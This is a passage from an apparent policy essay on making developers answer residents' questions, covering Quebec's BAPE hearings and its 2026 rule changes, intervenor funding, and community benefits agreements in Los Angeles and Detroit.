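Ali sent the survey to 165 people, and 69 replied. Of these, 86% of the dam's opponents and 51% of its supporters agreed that short deadlines limited how well people could take part. More than 90% of opponents and 43% of supporters agreed that applicants for projects like this have considerably more resources. The sample is small and contains more opponents than supporters. It also cannot show that the imbalance changed the decision. But the supporters had little reason to concede these points, so the imbalance was probably real.

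A lawyer for the dam's supporters defended the board, arguing that decisions like this ought to rest on expert evidence and that the board had preferred some of the opponents' experts on key ecological questions. This is a fair defense, but it also implies that residents who want to influence such a decision need experts of their own. The board approved the dam in 2014, and the project stalled three years later when the Supreme Court blocked a land swap it needed.

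Canada helps people pay for experts during an impact assessment. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Participant Funding Program* offers each recipient up to 8,000 Canadian dollars at the planning stage, 15,000 to review the company's study and the draft conditions, and 36,000 to take part in a panel hearing. Individuals, nonprofits and Indigenous communities can apply if they have a local interest or relevant knowledge. The money can go toward lawyers, experts and travel. Under the agency's 2022 guidelines, it cannot replace lost income, and some applicants get nothing because the yearly budget is fixed. A traffic study typically costs thousands of dollars, so a grant of this size might pay an expert to check part of the company's study but could not pay for a competing study.

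The California Public Utilities Commission pays groups only after it has made a decision, and only if it finds that they made a "substantial contribution" to it. In August 2026, its *Decision Granting Compensation to Small Business Utility Advocates* (2026) awarded an advocacy group for small businesses about $65,000 of the $79,000 it had claimed. This rewards useful work, but a group has to be able to wait for the money. The commission's list of pending claims (2026) from the same month includes one for more than $509,000 that two groups had filed in June 2024 and that was still with the staff.

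Payment afterwards may also favor groups that already do this work regularly. In a separate California program for insurance rates, Consumer Watchdog received 97% of the fees paid out in 2025, as Araullo reported in *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*. Critics complain that a few regulars dominate the program. Consumer Watchdog blames the difficulty of getting paid, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026). Both could be right. Residents near a single site have no fees from other cases to support them while they wait, so a duty to answer should include paying them at least some of the money up front.

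Other barriers cost less to remove. Many Massachusetts towns mail hearing notices to the owners of neighboring property, so a tenant next door to the site may never hear about the hearing. A rule can require notices to every household and a short, plain-language summary of the project. India's rules require a summary of the company's draft study in the local language as well as in English. An evening meeting suits people with day jobs but not night-shift workers or many parents, so it helps to hold a second session at another time and give each topic a fixed slot.

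None of these studies tested such measures individually. Einstein and colleagues doubt that practical changes will do much unless outreach also persuades people that taking part is worthwhile. That seems plausible and is a reason to let the funding cover local organizing as well as experts.

### Neighbors, opponents and a panel drawn by lot

The Massachusetts findings support a broader complaint that open hearings favor people who want nothing built. The traffic and noise from a new building affect a few streets, so the people there have a strong reason to attend. The benefits are spread thinly, and many future tenants live in other towns and don't know about the meeting.

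Neighbors' objections can change what gets built. Einstein and colleagues describe a proposal to turn an abandoned warehouse in Cambridge into four homes. After neighbors objected, the planning board asked for more studies, and the developer returned three months later with a plan for three homes, each with twice as much parking. In Worcester, a developer cut a 36-unit project to 24 units and then withdrew it.

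Open meetings don't always tilt toward opponents. Martin and Venugopal used a language model to score comments on land use in California and found about 24,500 strongly in favor of development and 13,100 strongly against. Their count of supporters includes developers and their representatives, so it overstates support among ordinary residents. Even so, a designer shouldn't assume that every open meeting will be as hostile as the ones around Boston.

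Defenders of open hearings reply that the people who will suffer the local harms should be heard first, because they have the most to lose and often know things the consultants missed. At one Massachusetts meeting, a woman pointed out that a nearby road already flooded and that nobody had assessed the effect on existing homes. Towns also opened up these meetings partly because developers had dominated local politics in the era of urban renewal. Einstein and colleagues accept much of this, and are unsure whether it is a problem that the most affected people are the most likely to speak.

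Whether the audience is representative matters less for questions than for comments. An official may treat a room full of hostile comments as a poll of the town, which is misleading if the people in the room aren't typical. But the answer to a question such as whether the company has studied flooding doesn't depend on who asks it. A skewed audience does harm mainly because some questions never come up. A room full of homeowners, for example, may not ask what a project will do to rents.

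One compromise is to let anyone ask and add a panel of residents drawn by lot. The panel would listen to the open session, read the written questions, and ask about whatever the audience had left out. It could also report which answers it found inadequate. The neighbors would keep their chance to speak, and the decision-makers would also hear from people with no particular reason to come. None of the American or New Zealand researchers tested this combination, so the case for it rests on reasoning.

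Panels that work alone have been tried more often, including on AI. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the European Union, 60 Belgians chosen by lot spent three weekends discussing AI in Europe and produced nine key messages (Davies, 2024, *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*). The prime minister thanked them and said that the results "can feed into" EU policies, according to *Citizen's panel on AI issues* by Belgium's Permanent Representation to the EU. This was not a promise to adopt any of the advice, or even to reply to it. The members approved their text on April 21 (Missions Publiques, 2024), but the European Parliament had already passed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, on March 13, so the panel could at most influence how officials applied the law and what they did next.

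The Centre for Governance and Scrutiny, an English charity that advises councils, warns in *Citizens assemblies deliberative democracy and neighbourhood governance* that "ambiguity about power can be more damaging than limited power." A rule that creates a panel should therefore state what the panel can do and set a deadline for the company and the deciding authority to reply to its report in writing.

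## Running a session in which the company must reply

A session needs someone to get answers from the company, and Quebec's hearings bureau, the BAPE, has done this for decades. The province's 1981 regulations already set out the basic design of its hearings, with separate sessions for questions and opinions. The environment minister gives the BAPE its mandates, but the bureau conducts its inquiries independently of both the ministry and the company. It cannot approve or refuse a project.

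### From the impact study to the report

The public stage begins when the ministry accepts the company's impact study as complete. The BAPE then puts the study and related documents online and opens an information period, which lasted 30 days under its 2018 handbook for companies, *Guide à l'intention de l'initiateur de projet*. At a public session during that period, BAPE staff explain the procedure for about 20 minutes, the company presents its project for about 20 minutes, and people then ask questions until no one has any more.

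Any resident, group or municipality can request a further consultation during the information period. If nobody does, the BAPE's work ends. Otherwise, the minister can choose among three kinds of mandate. A public hearing takes up to four months. A targeted consultation takes up to three months and concentrates on the concerns or groups the minister names. Mediation takes two months, happens in private, and suits disputes in which nobody fundamentally questions the need for the project.

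For a public hearing, the BAPE's president appoints a commission of one or more members. The commission first meets privately with the people who requested the hearing, then with the company, to explain the procedure. The company cannot otherwise speak to the commission in private.

The question sessions take place in the region where the company wants to build. The people who requested the hearing explain why, and the company presents its project. Anyone can then put a question to the commission's president, who passes it on to the company or to an expert from a ministry. This keeps the exchange from turning into a quarrel and lets the president rephrase a vague question or press for a clearer answer. The commissioners can also ask their own questions at any time. The BAPE streams the sessions live and publishes a stenographer's transcript.

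Several weeks later, the commission returns for the opinion sessions. People present written briefs or speak without one, and the commissioners question them. The company can correct factual errors, usually at the end of a session, but it cannot argue with anyone's opinion.

The commission then finishes its report, and the minister has 15 days to publish it. Cabinet decides based on the minister's recommendation, which draws on the report and the ministry's own analysis. From July to November 2026, for example, the BAPE examined a billion-dollar wind farm of 51 turbines in the Bas-Saint-Laurent region. According to the BAPE's *Projet de construction du parc éolien Pohénégamook–Picard–Saint-Antonin–Wolastokuk 2*, the commission thought the project could bring real benefits to the area but recommended limiting it to the 47 turbines the company needed to meet its contracts. It also advised the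 company to redo its assessment of cumulative effects.

The details of the procedure have changed only slightly over the years. The table compares the Éditeur officiel du Québec's *Règles de procédure relatives au déroulement des audiences publiques* (2012) with the draft rules that Publications du Québec printed in May 2026.

| Step | Rules as of 2012 | Draft rules of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| File public before the hearing | At least 30 days | No such clause, but at least 25 days between the BAPE receiving a mandate and starting it |
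| Notice of the first session | 5 clear days after a newspaper notice | 5 days after an online notice |
| Who summons the company | The BAPE | The commission's president |
| Who may ask questions | Anyone, through the commission | Anyone, through the president, until the question sessions end |
| Gap before the opinion sessions | At least 21 days | At least 25 days |
| Deadline for written briefs | 4 days before the opinion sessions | 5 days before, for people who also want to present them |
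| Report | The commission writes it | The commission writes it, and a member who dissents must give reasons |

People usually had longer to read the file than the 30-day minimum in the older rules. Under the 2018 procedure, a hearing could start no earlier than the 51st day after the information period opened. But if the minister thought a hearing was inevitable and skipped the information period, the hearing could start on the 25th day after the BAPE's mandate appeared in the public register. Anyone who copies the Quebec model should write the minimum reading time into the rule, counted from the day the complete file is public.

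### What the commission can compel

BAPE commissioners have the powers of members of a public inquiry, so they can require the company to provide information. The president can also summon anyone whose testimony or documents seem relevant. A ministry that receives a summons must send somebody who can answer for it.

The commission recognizes only one official spokesperson for the company, who can pass questions to colleagues. The BAPE tells companies that this person must be able to make commitments on their behalf. In one of the practice questions it gives companies, a resident asks what guarantee the company can offer that a river will still have trout after the mine closes. A press officer could describe the water treatment, but only someone with the authority to commit the company could promise to monitor the trout for 20 years.

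Companies often object that a document is commercially sensitive. Under the May draft, a company that wants to keep a document confidential must ask at a public session or in writing and give its reasons. The commission then publishes a written ruling with its own reasons. Some secrecy is justified. For example, the BAPE asks companies not to reveal where protected species live. But the draft doesn't list acceptable grounds, so the decision is largely up to the commissioners. The draft also lets them hold an extra closed session in exceptional cases, if they think this is in the public interest.

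These powers work best on information that already exists. A commission can demand a study from the company's files or ask for a new calculation, but it cannot get two seasons of bird counts within a four-month mandate, so it can only report that the counts are missing.

### When nobody knows the answer

The BAPE wants companies to answer during the session. If a question needs more research, the commission may give the company 48 hours. According to a BAPE leaflet for ministry experts, they can reply at a later session or in writing by a date they agree on with the commission. The answers go into the public file.

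The gap before the opinion sessions therefore gives residents time both to read and to use the late answers in their briefs. A weakness of this arrangement is that the commission keeps sending the company written questions while it drafts the report. The BAPE publishes the replies, but residents cannot comment at the hearing on any that arrive after the opinion sessions.

Agnico Eagle's plan to open the Akasaba West mine was the subject of a hearing in nearby Val-d'Or in 2017. The transcript of the afternoon session on February 1, in the BAPE's *Enquête et audience publique sur le projet d'ouverture et d'exploitation* (2017), opens with the president asking whether the mining company has anything to file from the day before. Its spokesperson, Jean-François Doyon, had brought the documents requested at the previous session, including a review of research on the multilayer cover that the company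 might put over its waste rock, an explanation of when it had surveyed birds, and a written calculation of the greenhouse gas emissions linked to a haul road.

The company then corrected several of its own answers. A consultant had said that one comparison of ways to restore the site ignored costs, but it included them. Another representative, Mélanie Roy, had described 35-tonne trucks, but 35 tonnes was the load, and a full truck weighed 50. She had also said the company had 13.5 million tonnes of mine tailings available to restore Manitou, an older site. The true figure was 18.5 million, and she blamed the mistake on nerves. The company had promised 24 million tonnes, and Akasaba would supply another 5 million, so the correction reduced the shortfall from 5.5 million tonnes to half a million.

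Nobody in the audience was likely to catch that error. The company probably corrected it because its statements were being transcribed and it had to come back the next day. If there had been only a single evening session, the wrong number would have stayed in the record.

The president also checked one of the company's answers with the environment ministry. He asked whether the company could fill the old pit with water faster by drawing on nearby streams. The company's engineer, Rosaire Émond, replied that the streams were very small and that the company hadn't studied the idea. The president then put the same question to the ministry, and within minutes its specialist had explained the legal limits on pumping from a stream and agreed that there was little potential.

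This back-and-forth takes time. Residents asked no questions until page 19 of the transcript, and the commissioners' own questions to the specialists took up much of the rest of the afternoon. The Grosse Île hearing continued the next evening in Cap-aux-Meules. The commission at Grosse Île spent about seven minutes on each question, and at that rate 100 questions would take about 12 hours. A rule for a large project should therefore provide for several sessions and let people submit questions in writing.

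At the Grosse Île session, the BAPE provided simultaneous interpretation, with headsets for people who wanted to listen in English. Welma Clarke, a resident who had helped start a petition for a referendum on the wind farm, told CFIM that the language barrier may still have discouraged many people from staying until the end. The petition had 198 signatures, far more than the number of people who attended.

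### What changed on December 1, 2026

A law that Quebec passed in May 2025 gave the BAPE a larger role starting on December 1, 2026. The BAPE's *Projet Scarabec*, an online comic about a beetle farm in a fictional village, confirms that since then the BAPE has organized the first public consultation on each project, which the ministry used to do.

Under the change, the BAPE must tell the minister which concerns raised at the first consultation, on the company's notice of intention, are relevant enough for the impact study to cover. The BAPE also takes formal charge of the later information period on the finished study, which was previously the company's legal responsibility.

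The third change is to how requests for a hearing are handled. Previously, the minister rejected requests that seemed frivolous and passed the rest to the BAPE, which had 20 days to recommend a type of mandate, as a flowchart from the BAPE (2019) shows. Now every request that meets the formal criteria goes to the BAPE, which advises on whether to hold a consultation and, if so, which kind, and must follow published criteria. According to Déry's memo, the minister has to approve those published criteria and still decides whether the BAPE gets a mandate.

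The new rules of procedure take effect on the same date. The BAPE's members adopted a draft in April 2026, and the public had 45 days to comment before the government could approve a final text. The BAPE could amend the draft during that time, so anyone relying on a deadline in the table should check the approved version. Hearings already under way on November 30 continue under the 2018 rules.

The draft requires the company to answer the public's questions at the session on the finished study, but it doesn't explicitly require this at the earlier session on the notice of intention, where answers could change the most. At that earlier session, the company must present the project, the planned scope of its study and the likely issues, and people are supposed to be able to get answers. Companies will probably answer anyway, since refusing in front of a local audience would look bad. Anyone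 designing such a rule should still state the duty explicitly for both sessions.

Information periods are not inquiries, so a BAPE employee presides instead of a commissioner, and the inquiry powers don't apply. The AQÉI, Quebec's association of impact assessment professionals, objected to this part of the draft in July 2026. It argued that the person in charge now has to chair the discussion, note what the company adds to its plans, and sometimes ask for clarification to understand an answer. Because this takes more knowledge of the project than the old role did, the association wanted the rules to spell out the job. It also wanted any analyst who assists to sign the summary. The association seems right, because a chair who doesn't know the file cannot tell when an answer is incomplete.

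In a smaller change that may matter to older residents, the BAPE no longer has to advertise its mandates in a newspaper. It posts them on its website and uses whatever other means it thinks will reach people.

### Written questions at the energy board

Quebec's energy board, the Régie de l'énergie, sets the rates utilities can charge and gets most of its answers in writing. Participants in a case send the utility numbered questions, called requests for information, which are a form of written interrogatory. The utility files its answers with the board.

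In 2026, in a case on electricity rates for data centers (R-4333-2026), the board required the utility, Hydro-Québec, to complete one of its answers. Hydro-Québec did, but it filed the completed answer with parts blacked out.

The ruling shows the main advantage of this device over a question session: a participant who questions the company at the energy board can demand a decision on whether the answer is good enough. At a BAPE hearing, a resident who gets a poor answer depends on the president to pursue it. The energy board also has leverage over the company, because the utility needs its approval to change a rate.

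A redacted answer can satisfy the board, which can read the full version, while giving the public very little information. The law that governs the board allows it to restrict disclosure if the confidential nature of the information or the public interest requires this. A company that wants secrecy must explain what kind of information is involved and what harm its release would cause. The board weighs the company's reasons against how far secrecy would keep participants from testing the evidence and the public from understanding the decision. It can grant secrecy for only part of a document or for a limited time. It can also let participants' lawyers and experts read the full version if they sign an undertaking not to share it.

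Deciding how much to disclose about data centers' power use is hard. A utility might argue that a single customer's expected use reveals that customer's business plans. A consumer group might reply that people can't tell whether households will end up paying for new power lines unless they know how much power the data centers will use and when. Publishing the total for all data centers would often satisfy both, provided there are enough of them that nobody can work out how much any one will use.

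Canadian courts apply a stricter test for sealing information, which the Supreme Court restated in 2021 in *Sherman Estate v. Donovan*. Whoever wants secrecy must show that openness poses a serious risk to an important public interest, that no milder measure would prevent the harm, and that the benefits of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks. Embarrassment alone is not enough. Rules requiring companies to answer could use this test by default and also require them to publish a summary of whatever they black out.

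Taking part in an energy board hearing is harder than attending a meeting in a school gym. In a recent case involving the gas distributor Énergir, the Régie de l'énergie automatically recognized the organizations that had taken part in two earlier rate cases. Anyone else could file written comments by the deadline. Recognized participants therefore tend to be the same organizations from one case to the next, and only they can question the utility and demand a ruling.

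### Compared with an American comment hearing

At the usual American comment hearing, like the one on xAI's turbines in Southaven, the company doesn't have to reply, and no tribunal can rule on a reply. But more than twice as many people spoke in Southaven as at Grosse Île in Quebec, in slightly less time, and some residents want to object more than they want information. The BAPE accommodates them by holding separate opinion sessions, which work much like an American hearing, except that the speakers have already had the company's answers and a few weeks to study them. An American agency could get the same benefit by keeping its comment hearing and adding a question session about a month earlier.

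Separating the questions from the comments also makes the comments more useful. A resident in Quebec who worries about noise at night can first ask how loud the machines will be at the nearest house, then argue in a brief that the figure is too high or that the company measured it badly. Residents in Southaven could only say they were worried, which gives officials less to work with than a comment about a number on the record.

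### How sessions fail and where it shows

A session can follow every rule and still leave residents without answers. Most failures show up in the transcript or the file, so someone who wasn't there can find them later.

| Failure | Sign in the record | A rule that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The company defers an answer until after the decision | A promise to study the matter, with no date; a reply dated after the opinion sessions or the permit | A deadline for each open question, before the opinion sessions |
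| A study is missing | A general assurance in reply to a specific question, with no document filed | A list of missing studies in the report |
| The spokesperson lacks authority | Repeated offers to check with head office; no commitments in the transcript | A spokesperson who can commit the company |
| Notice is short | Few days between the posting of the full file and the session; requests for more time | A minimum period that starts when the file is complete |
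| Confidentiality goes too far | Blacked-out passages with no ruling or no stated harm | A written ruling and a public summary |
| Time runs out | People still on the speakers' list at the end | Another session, or written answers to the remaining questions |
| People cannot follow | Falling attendance during the evening; the same question several times | Interpretation and a plain summary |

Deferred answers are the hardest to judge, because some delay is normal. Agnico Eagle's overnight filings were late too, but they improved the record. Deferred answers should be judged by whether they arrive while people can still use them.

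The Akasaba transcript contains a deferral of the more worrying kind. Residents had complained that the company didn't seem to know how it would restore the site. Émond replied that the company still had some time, since the restoration plan would keep evolving until it was carried out. He explained that the flooded pit would hold a mixture of groundwater, rain and runoff in contact with rock, each with its own chemistry. The company had been collecting groundwater data for two or three years and had sampled the rock only through drill cores.

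This may well have been an honest answer, since nobody can fully test rock that is still underground. But if the government approved the mine on that basis, the public would learn the result only after the decision. A commission can deal with this by separating the tests the company could finish before approval from those that have to wait, and asking for a date for each. A reader who finds a promise of further study in a transcript should look for that date.

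An authority can meet its legal minimum for notice and still leave people little time to prepare. The BAPE's draft requires only five days between announcing the details of the first session and holding it. The mandate becomes public earlier, so people who follow the project can plan ahead, but someone who first hears about the hearing from a neighbor may have almost no time to read the file.

One offer to check with head office is weak evidence that a spokesperson lacks authority. If the transcript contains a dozen such offers and no commitments, the company probably sent the wrong person, and the chair should have asked for someone else after the first evening.

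The most useful tool would be a public log that records, for every question, who has to answer it, when the answer is due, which document contains the reply, and whether the chair considers the question answered. Anyone could then count how many answers arrived before the opinion sessions began. The BAPE's transcripts and document lists contain most of this information, but a reader has to piece it together. A log would also make it easier to produce formal opinions on the quality of a company's replies, as France's CNDP does.

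A company could close every line in the log with a useless reply, so the chair's judgment of each answer matters more than the count. The chair needs enough time and technical help to make that judgment.

### Advice that ministers can ignore

Critics of the BAPE have two main complaints. The BAPE only advises, so a company can answer badly and still get its permit. Ministers also control its mandates, so a government that expects an embarrassing hearing may be able to avoid one.

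The Centre québécois du droit de l'environnement (CQDE), an environmental law group, made a version of the second complaint about an earlier reform. Its 2016 brief to the legislature, *Consultation sur le Projet de loi 102*, welcomed better access to environmental information and, with more reservations, some new rights to participate. But it objected that the bill gave the minister too many discretionary powers and set no criteria for using them. Its examples of past disputes included the lack of a BAPE hearing on Energy East, a proposed oil pipeline.

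The usual defense of the advisory role is that elected ministers should make the final decision, since voters can remove them but not a commissioner. A second, practical argument is that a commission with no decision to defend can question both the company and the ministry bluntly. Its report must become public within 15 days, so if Cabinet approves all 51 turbines in Bas-Saint-Laurent, everyone will be able to see that the commission recommended 47.

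This is a reasonable defense, but it relies on somebody noticing and caring. The rules of procedure don't require Cabinet to explain why it departed from a report. Adding that requirement would leave the decision with ministers but make it harder for them to quietly ignore the BAPE.

The 2025 law partly addresses the complaint about mandates. The minister can no longer dismiss a request for a hearing as frivolous before the BAPE has seen it, and a minister who refuses a hearing that the BAPE has recommended under published criteria will have more to explain. But the minister approves those criteria and still makes the final decision. The rules have been in force for only a few days, so nobody knows yet how often ministers will go against the BAPE's advice.

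A legislature that wanted to go further could require a hearing whenever, say, 100 residents ask for one. This would lead to some unnecessary hearings, and well-organized communities would find it easier to collect the signatures. But that seems a smaller risk than letting a government that wants a project decide whether its developer has to answer questions.

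## Turning answers into enforceable promises

A company's answer at a hearing rarely binds it. Suppose a spokesperson tells residents that a new plant will be quiet at night, and it turns out to be loud. The residents can quote the transcript, but in most places they can't sue over the noise, because no authority made the answer a requirement and the company never signed a contract with them. The answer becomes enforceable once somebody writes it into a condition of approval, a public agreement or a community benefits agreement.

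| | Condition of approval | Public agreement | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it | The authority that issued the permit, and residents where a law lets them sue | The local government | The groups that signed |
| Remedy | A fine, an order to fix the problem, or loss of the permit | Withheld building permits, repayment of subsidies, or a lawsuit | A court order or damages, depending on the contract |
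| Who monitors | Inspectors, who often rely on the company's own reports | A city office | The groups themselves, unless the contract pays somebody else |

An authority can add a condition that the company must build and run the project as it described on the record. This covers every answer, but it only helps if the answers were precise, since an inspector can't measure compliance with a promise to be "quiet." Residents also depend on the authority to enforce the condition, unless a law lets them sue, as the US Clean Air Act does when a company breaks its air permit.

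The US Supreme Court limits what officials can demand in return for a permit. As Vicki Been explained in *Community Benefits Agreements*, a 2010 law review article, a condition must have an "essential nexus" with the harm that would have justified refusing the project, and must be roughly proportional to it. A city can make a developer pay for the traffic a building causes, but a minimum wage for the building's shops would be harder to defend. These limits do not apply to private contracts, though Been thought courts might apply them if officials had pushed the developer into signing. A city also has more freedom to set conditions on subsidies, because a developer can turn the money down.

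### What the community can withhold

The best-documented CBA is the 2001 agreement for the entertainment district beside the Staples Center in Los Angeles, which Marantz (2015) examined in *What Do Community Benefits Agreements Deliver?* The arena's owners announced the project in May 2000. Community organizers and unions then built a coalition that at its largest included 29 organizations and about 300 nearby residents.

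The coalition could withhold its support at public hearings and with elected officials. It could also withhold a promise not to sue under the California Environmental Quality Act, which lets private groups challenge the government's study of a project's effects. Been points out that even a weak lawsuit can be expensive for a developer, because developers and their lenders are unlikely to spend much until the deadline for suing has passed. The developer, Anschutz Entertainment Group (AEG), was also in a hurry to get its approvals before term limits removed the mayor and several council members who favored the project.

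The negotiations took five months. Experienced negotiators and lawyers represented the coalition. *Community Benefits Agreements*, the standard practitioners' handbook by Gross, LeRoy and Janis-Aparicio, recommends this when the developer has a lawyer. In a separate contract, coalition members promised to testify for the project and to waive certain legal claims. In return, they got the right to enforce the CBA in court without waiting for the city. AEG had its city council approvals three months after signing. The city later gave the project subsidies worth an estimated $82 million.

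A coalition can credibly threaten only what its most powerful members are prepared to do, and this coalition's members limited how hard it could bargain. The president of the hotel workers' union was wary of delaying a project that would create union jobs. Some members wanted to rethink the whole design, but that didn't happen, and the deal left out most of the environmental measures the coalition proposed.

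Been lists other reasons why a developer might sign. Bargaining with neighbors may cost less than bargaining with officials, the publicity may be better, and the developer may expect lax enforcement. A coalition should therefore not treat a developer's eagerness to sign as evidence that it will keep its promises.

Communities can get leverage from government contracts as well as from land. In Minneapolis, the company that won the contract for a citywide wireless network agreed to pay into a fund for affordable internet access. Community groups had influence because the company wanted the city's business. The same approach could work for decisions that need no permit, such as the release of an AI model, if a government is a large customer of the developer.

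### What Los Angeles received

Marantz compared the text of the agreement with public records and interviewed 30 people. The table lists the main promises on jobs, housing and parks.

| Promise | Legally binding? | Result by 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| **Jobs:** 70% of jobs pay a living wage | No, only a goal | 73% in 2013; earlier years unknown |
| Yearly public report on those jobs | Yes | No report until 2014 |
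| Half of job openings go to displaced, local or low-income applicants | No, only a goal | Unknown |
| Yearly report on that hiring | Unclear | No report found |
| **Housing:** affordable homes equal to 20% of the homes in the district | Unclear | Met, on a generous reading |
| $650,000 in interest-free loans to affordable housing developers | Yes | Lent |
| Priority for family homes when building off-site | Unclear | 200 of 377 units are in a dormitory |
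| **Parks:** $1 million for parks and recreation | Yes | Paid |
| Park projects finished within five years | Unclear | Park on time; recreation center almost six years late |

The jobs figure is less reliable than it looks. AEG filed its first report on the day that Marantz emailed its lawyer to ask for one. The report covered 4,667 jobs, including 613 at the Staples Center that the agreement required AEG to leave out. AEG said those employees also worked elsewhere in the district. Without them, the share of living wage jobs is 69.6%, just short of the goal. AEG also counted any job under a union contract as a living wage job, whatever it paid. In the district's restaurants, only about 20% of jobs met the standard.

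The CBA may not be the reason for the better-paid jobs either. The city already had a living wage law that probably covered many of these employers, and the unions had their own contracts. A law firm and a broadcaster in the district would presumably have paid well anyway.

The available evidence isn't enough to check whether AEG kept its hiring promise. A nonprofit whose work AEG paid for was supposed to report on hiring, but it hadn't signed the contract. Marantz repeatedly asked the nonprofit for the reports and got none, and neither the city clerk nor AEG had any record of them. Saito and Truong (2014), in *The L.A. Live Community Benefits Agreement*, view the deal more favorably and conclude that AEG met its hiring goals. Marantz objects that the agreement defined the goal for the whole district over six-month periods, and they give no such figures.

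The housing promise shows how much can depend on one phrase. Developers had to "develop or cause to be developed" the affordable homes, but the CBA did not define "cause." At first, the city's own contract with AEG made up for this gap by barring building permits for more than 250 market-rate homes until at least 40 affordable ones existed, which gave AEG a strong reason to get them built.

Then AEG sold some of the land and asked the city to clarify who owed what. The revised 2005 contract capped future contributions at $40,000 per affordable home, with no adjustment for inflation. Coalition members protested that this was too little, but the vague wording left them little legal recourse. Marantz estimates that the developers contributed about $13.2 million, roughly a tenth of the cost of building 366 homes. Most of the rest came from public programs and from banks legally required to invest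 in poorer areas.

One of the new developers received credit for helping pay for a dormitory for people aged 16 to 24 in job training. A coalition lawyer argued that this broke the promise to prioritize families. The coalition then agreed to drop the matter in exchange for contributions to a community land trust, and AEG and the other developer's parent company paid $200,000 each.

An apartment building a block away, which had no CBA, provides a rough comparison. It had to reserve a larger share of its homes for people on very low incomes, because it used federal tax credits and a city agency insisted. But it had no apartments with three or four bedrooms, while the projects that AEG supported had 84. The larger apartments are probably the clearest gain from the housing terms. One building can't show what would have happened in the district without the agreement.

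The parks money may not have been extra. AEG could ask the city to deduct it from fees that any developer there would have owed, and the coalition had promised to support the request. But the coalition had a reason to accept this. A city audit had criticized the parks department for spending such fees slowly, and a coalition lawyer told Marantz that the group wanted control over the money.

Marantz concluded that the developers technically complied with many of the terms, but that it was unclear whether the neighborhood got more than existing laws and union contracts would have provided. He did not try to measure whether the campaign made local groups stronger, which advocates consider a major benefit. Later agreements may have fixed this one's drafting problems, but the reporting problem may have lasted. Bhusal, writing for the campaign site NOlympics LA, reports that the public in Los Angeles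 typically cannot see the yearly reports on CBAs.

### Detroit makes the negotiation compulsory

Detroit became the first major American city to require such negotiations by law. Two versions were on the ballot in November 2016, according to *Detroit's Community Benefits Ordinance* (Saha, Fraser and colleagues, 2024). A neighborhood coalition wanted developers to sign a contract with residents for any project of $15 million or more that received at least $300,000 in tax incentives. The city council's milder version won with 53% of the vote.

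The ordinance covers projects worth at least $75 million that also receive either $1 million in property tax relief or city land worth $1 million. A $71 million redevelopment therefore received $32.7 million in tax incentives with no agreement, and a $400 million Amazon distribution center was exempt because it took no city tax incentives. Like India's five-hectare rule for mines, the $75 million threshold gives developers a reason to stay under it. An attempt to lower it to $50 million failed in 2021.

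For each project, the planning department maps an "impact area" and invites its residents to two meetings. At the first, residents nominate candidates for a nine-member neighborhood advisory council. At the second, those present elect two members. The planning department then picks four, the city council members who represent the whole city pick two, and the city council member for the district picks one. Candidates must attend the second meeting in person, which excludes some people with jobs or small children.

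The neighborhood council then gives the developer a list of requests. The developer must accept each one, propose a change, or refuse and explain why, which amounts to a modest duty to answer. After the members vote on the package, it goes to the city council and becomes part of the city's contract with the developer. Despite the ordinance's name, the result is a public agreement that residents cannot enforce in court themselves.

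By 2024, 11 projects had completed the process and four were going through it. The 11 completed projects came with more than 375 commitments, and each project's commitments included something on jobs and affordable housing. Ford, for example, promised $10 million for housing, job training and neighborhood improvements when it renovated the old central train station.

Saha and colleagues interviewed seven people, five of whom had served on a neighborhood council. Only one interviewee, a council member, was also a developer, so the interviews are a poor guide to how developers see the process. The interviewees' complaints are consistent with the public record, however.

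Time was a common complaint. Negotiations usually last two or three months, with four to nine public meetings, while a developer may have been talking to the city for much longer. One member called the process the "last checkbox" on a deal already done. City officials replied that a project has to stay viable, and that since 2021 the neighborhood councils have received all essential documents when negotiations start.

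Detroit has kept to this pace even for very large projects. In September 2026, General Motors and the developer Bedrock were seeking nearly $473 million in additional tax incentives for their $2.24 billion redevelopment of the Renaissance Center (Kast and Falconer, *Renaissance Center redevelopment plan seeks $473M in additional tax incentives*). Residents elected their members of the neighborhood council around the start of that month (CBS News, *Detroiters elect residents to scrutinize Renaissance Center redevelopment*). By November 5, eight of the neighborhood council's nine members had signed a letter supporting the benefits agreement (Cunningham, 2026, *RenCen project*). The city council approved the plan 7–2 the same month.

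Members also lacked lawyers, training and any way to judge what a promise was worth. The city valued the benefits from one downtown project at $167 million, compared with $800 million in tax incentives. The developer of another project promised more than $600 million in benefits, but the Sugar Law Center, a nonprofit that monitors the ordinance, estimated their real value at closer to $9 million because the total included programs that already existed and nonbinding language. An earlier analysis of the first ten agreements found that at least 20% of the benefits duplicated existing policies.

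Enforcement is the weakest part. A city office asks developers for updates twice a year and publishes whether each commitment is on track, but in early 2020 only one employee did this work. The office cannot fine anyone, but it can refer a case to the city council, which can reclaim subsidies, cancel land sales, charge fees or sue. As of 2024, the council had never punished a developer. Officials say it didn't need to, because developers generally complied after a warning.

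The carmaker Stellantis is the main exception. It expanded its Detroit plants under a $2.5 billion plan announced in 2019 and promised, among other things, to obey all environmental laws. In August 2021, the city's report listed no commitment as off track, although neighbors were already complaining of foul smells and headaches. Within weeks, the state environmental regulator found that the factory was releasing fumes its equipment should have cleaned, and issued the first of a series of violation notices.

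The state fined Stellantis about $136,000 and ordered it to install new equipment. Settling with the state cost the company about $283,000 in total, or 0.01% of the cost of the plan. The city marked the promise as off track in 2022 but did not refer the company to the council. The state's permit enforcement was weak, but it did more than the benefits agreement because inspectors checked the factory and the regulator could fine the company without asking elected politicians to punish a major employer.

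In September 2026, Detroit began requiring criminal and civil background checks on developers who want tax incentives (Jones and Herak, *Detroit adds background checks for developers seeking tax incentives*). Saha and colleagues had recommended refusing subsidies to developers with a history of breaking environmental or labor laws. The checks will only matter if the city refuses incentives to some developers with such a history.

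### Who spoke for Brooklyn

The agreement for Atlantic Yards in Brooklyn shows what can happen when a developer chooses whom it negotiates with. In December 2003, Forest City Ratner announced plans for a basketball arena with housing, offices and shops on 21 acres. It proposed a CBA as part of its campaign to win support and invited community groups to meet. Opponents of the arena did not take part, and people disagree about whether the developer excluded them or they refused.

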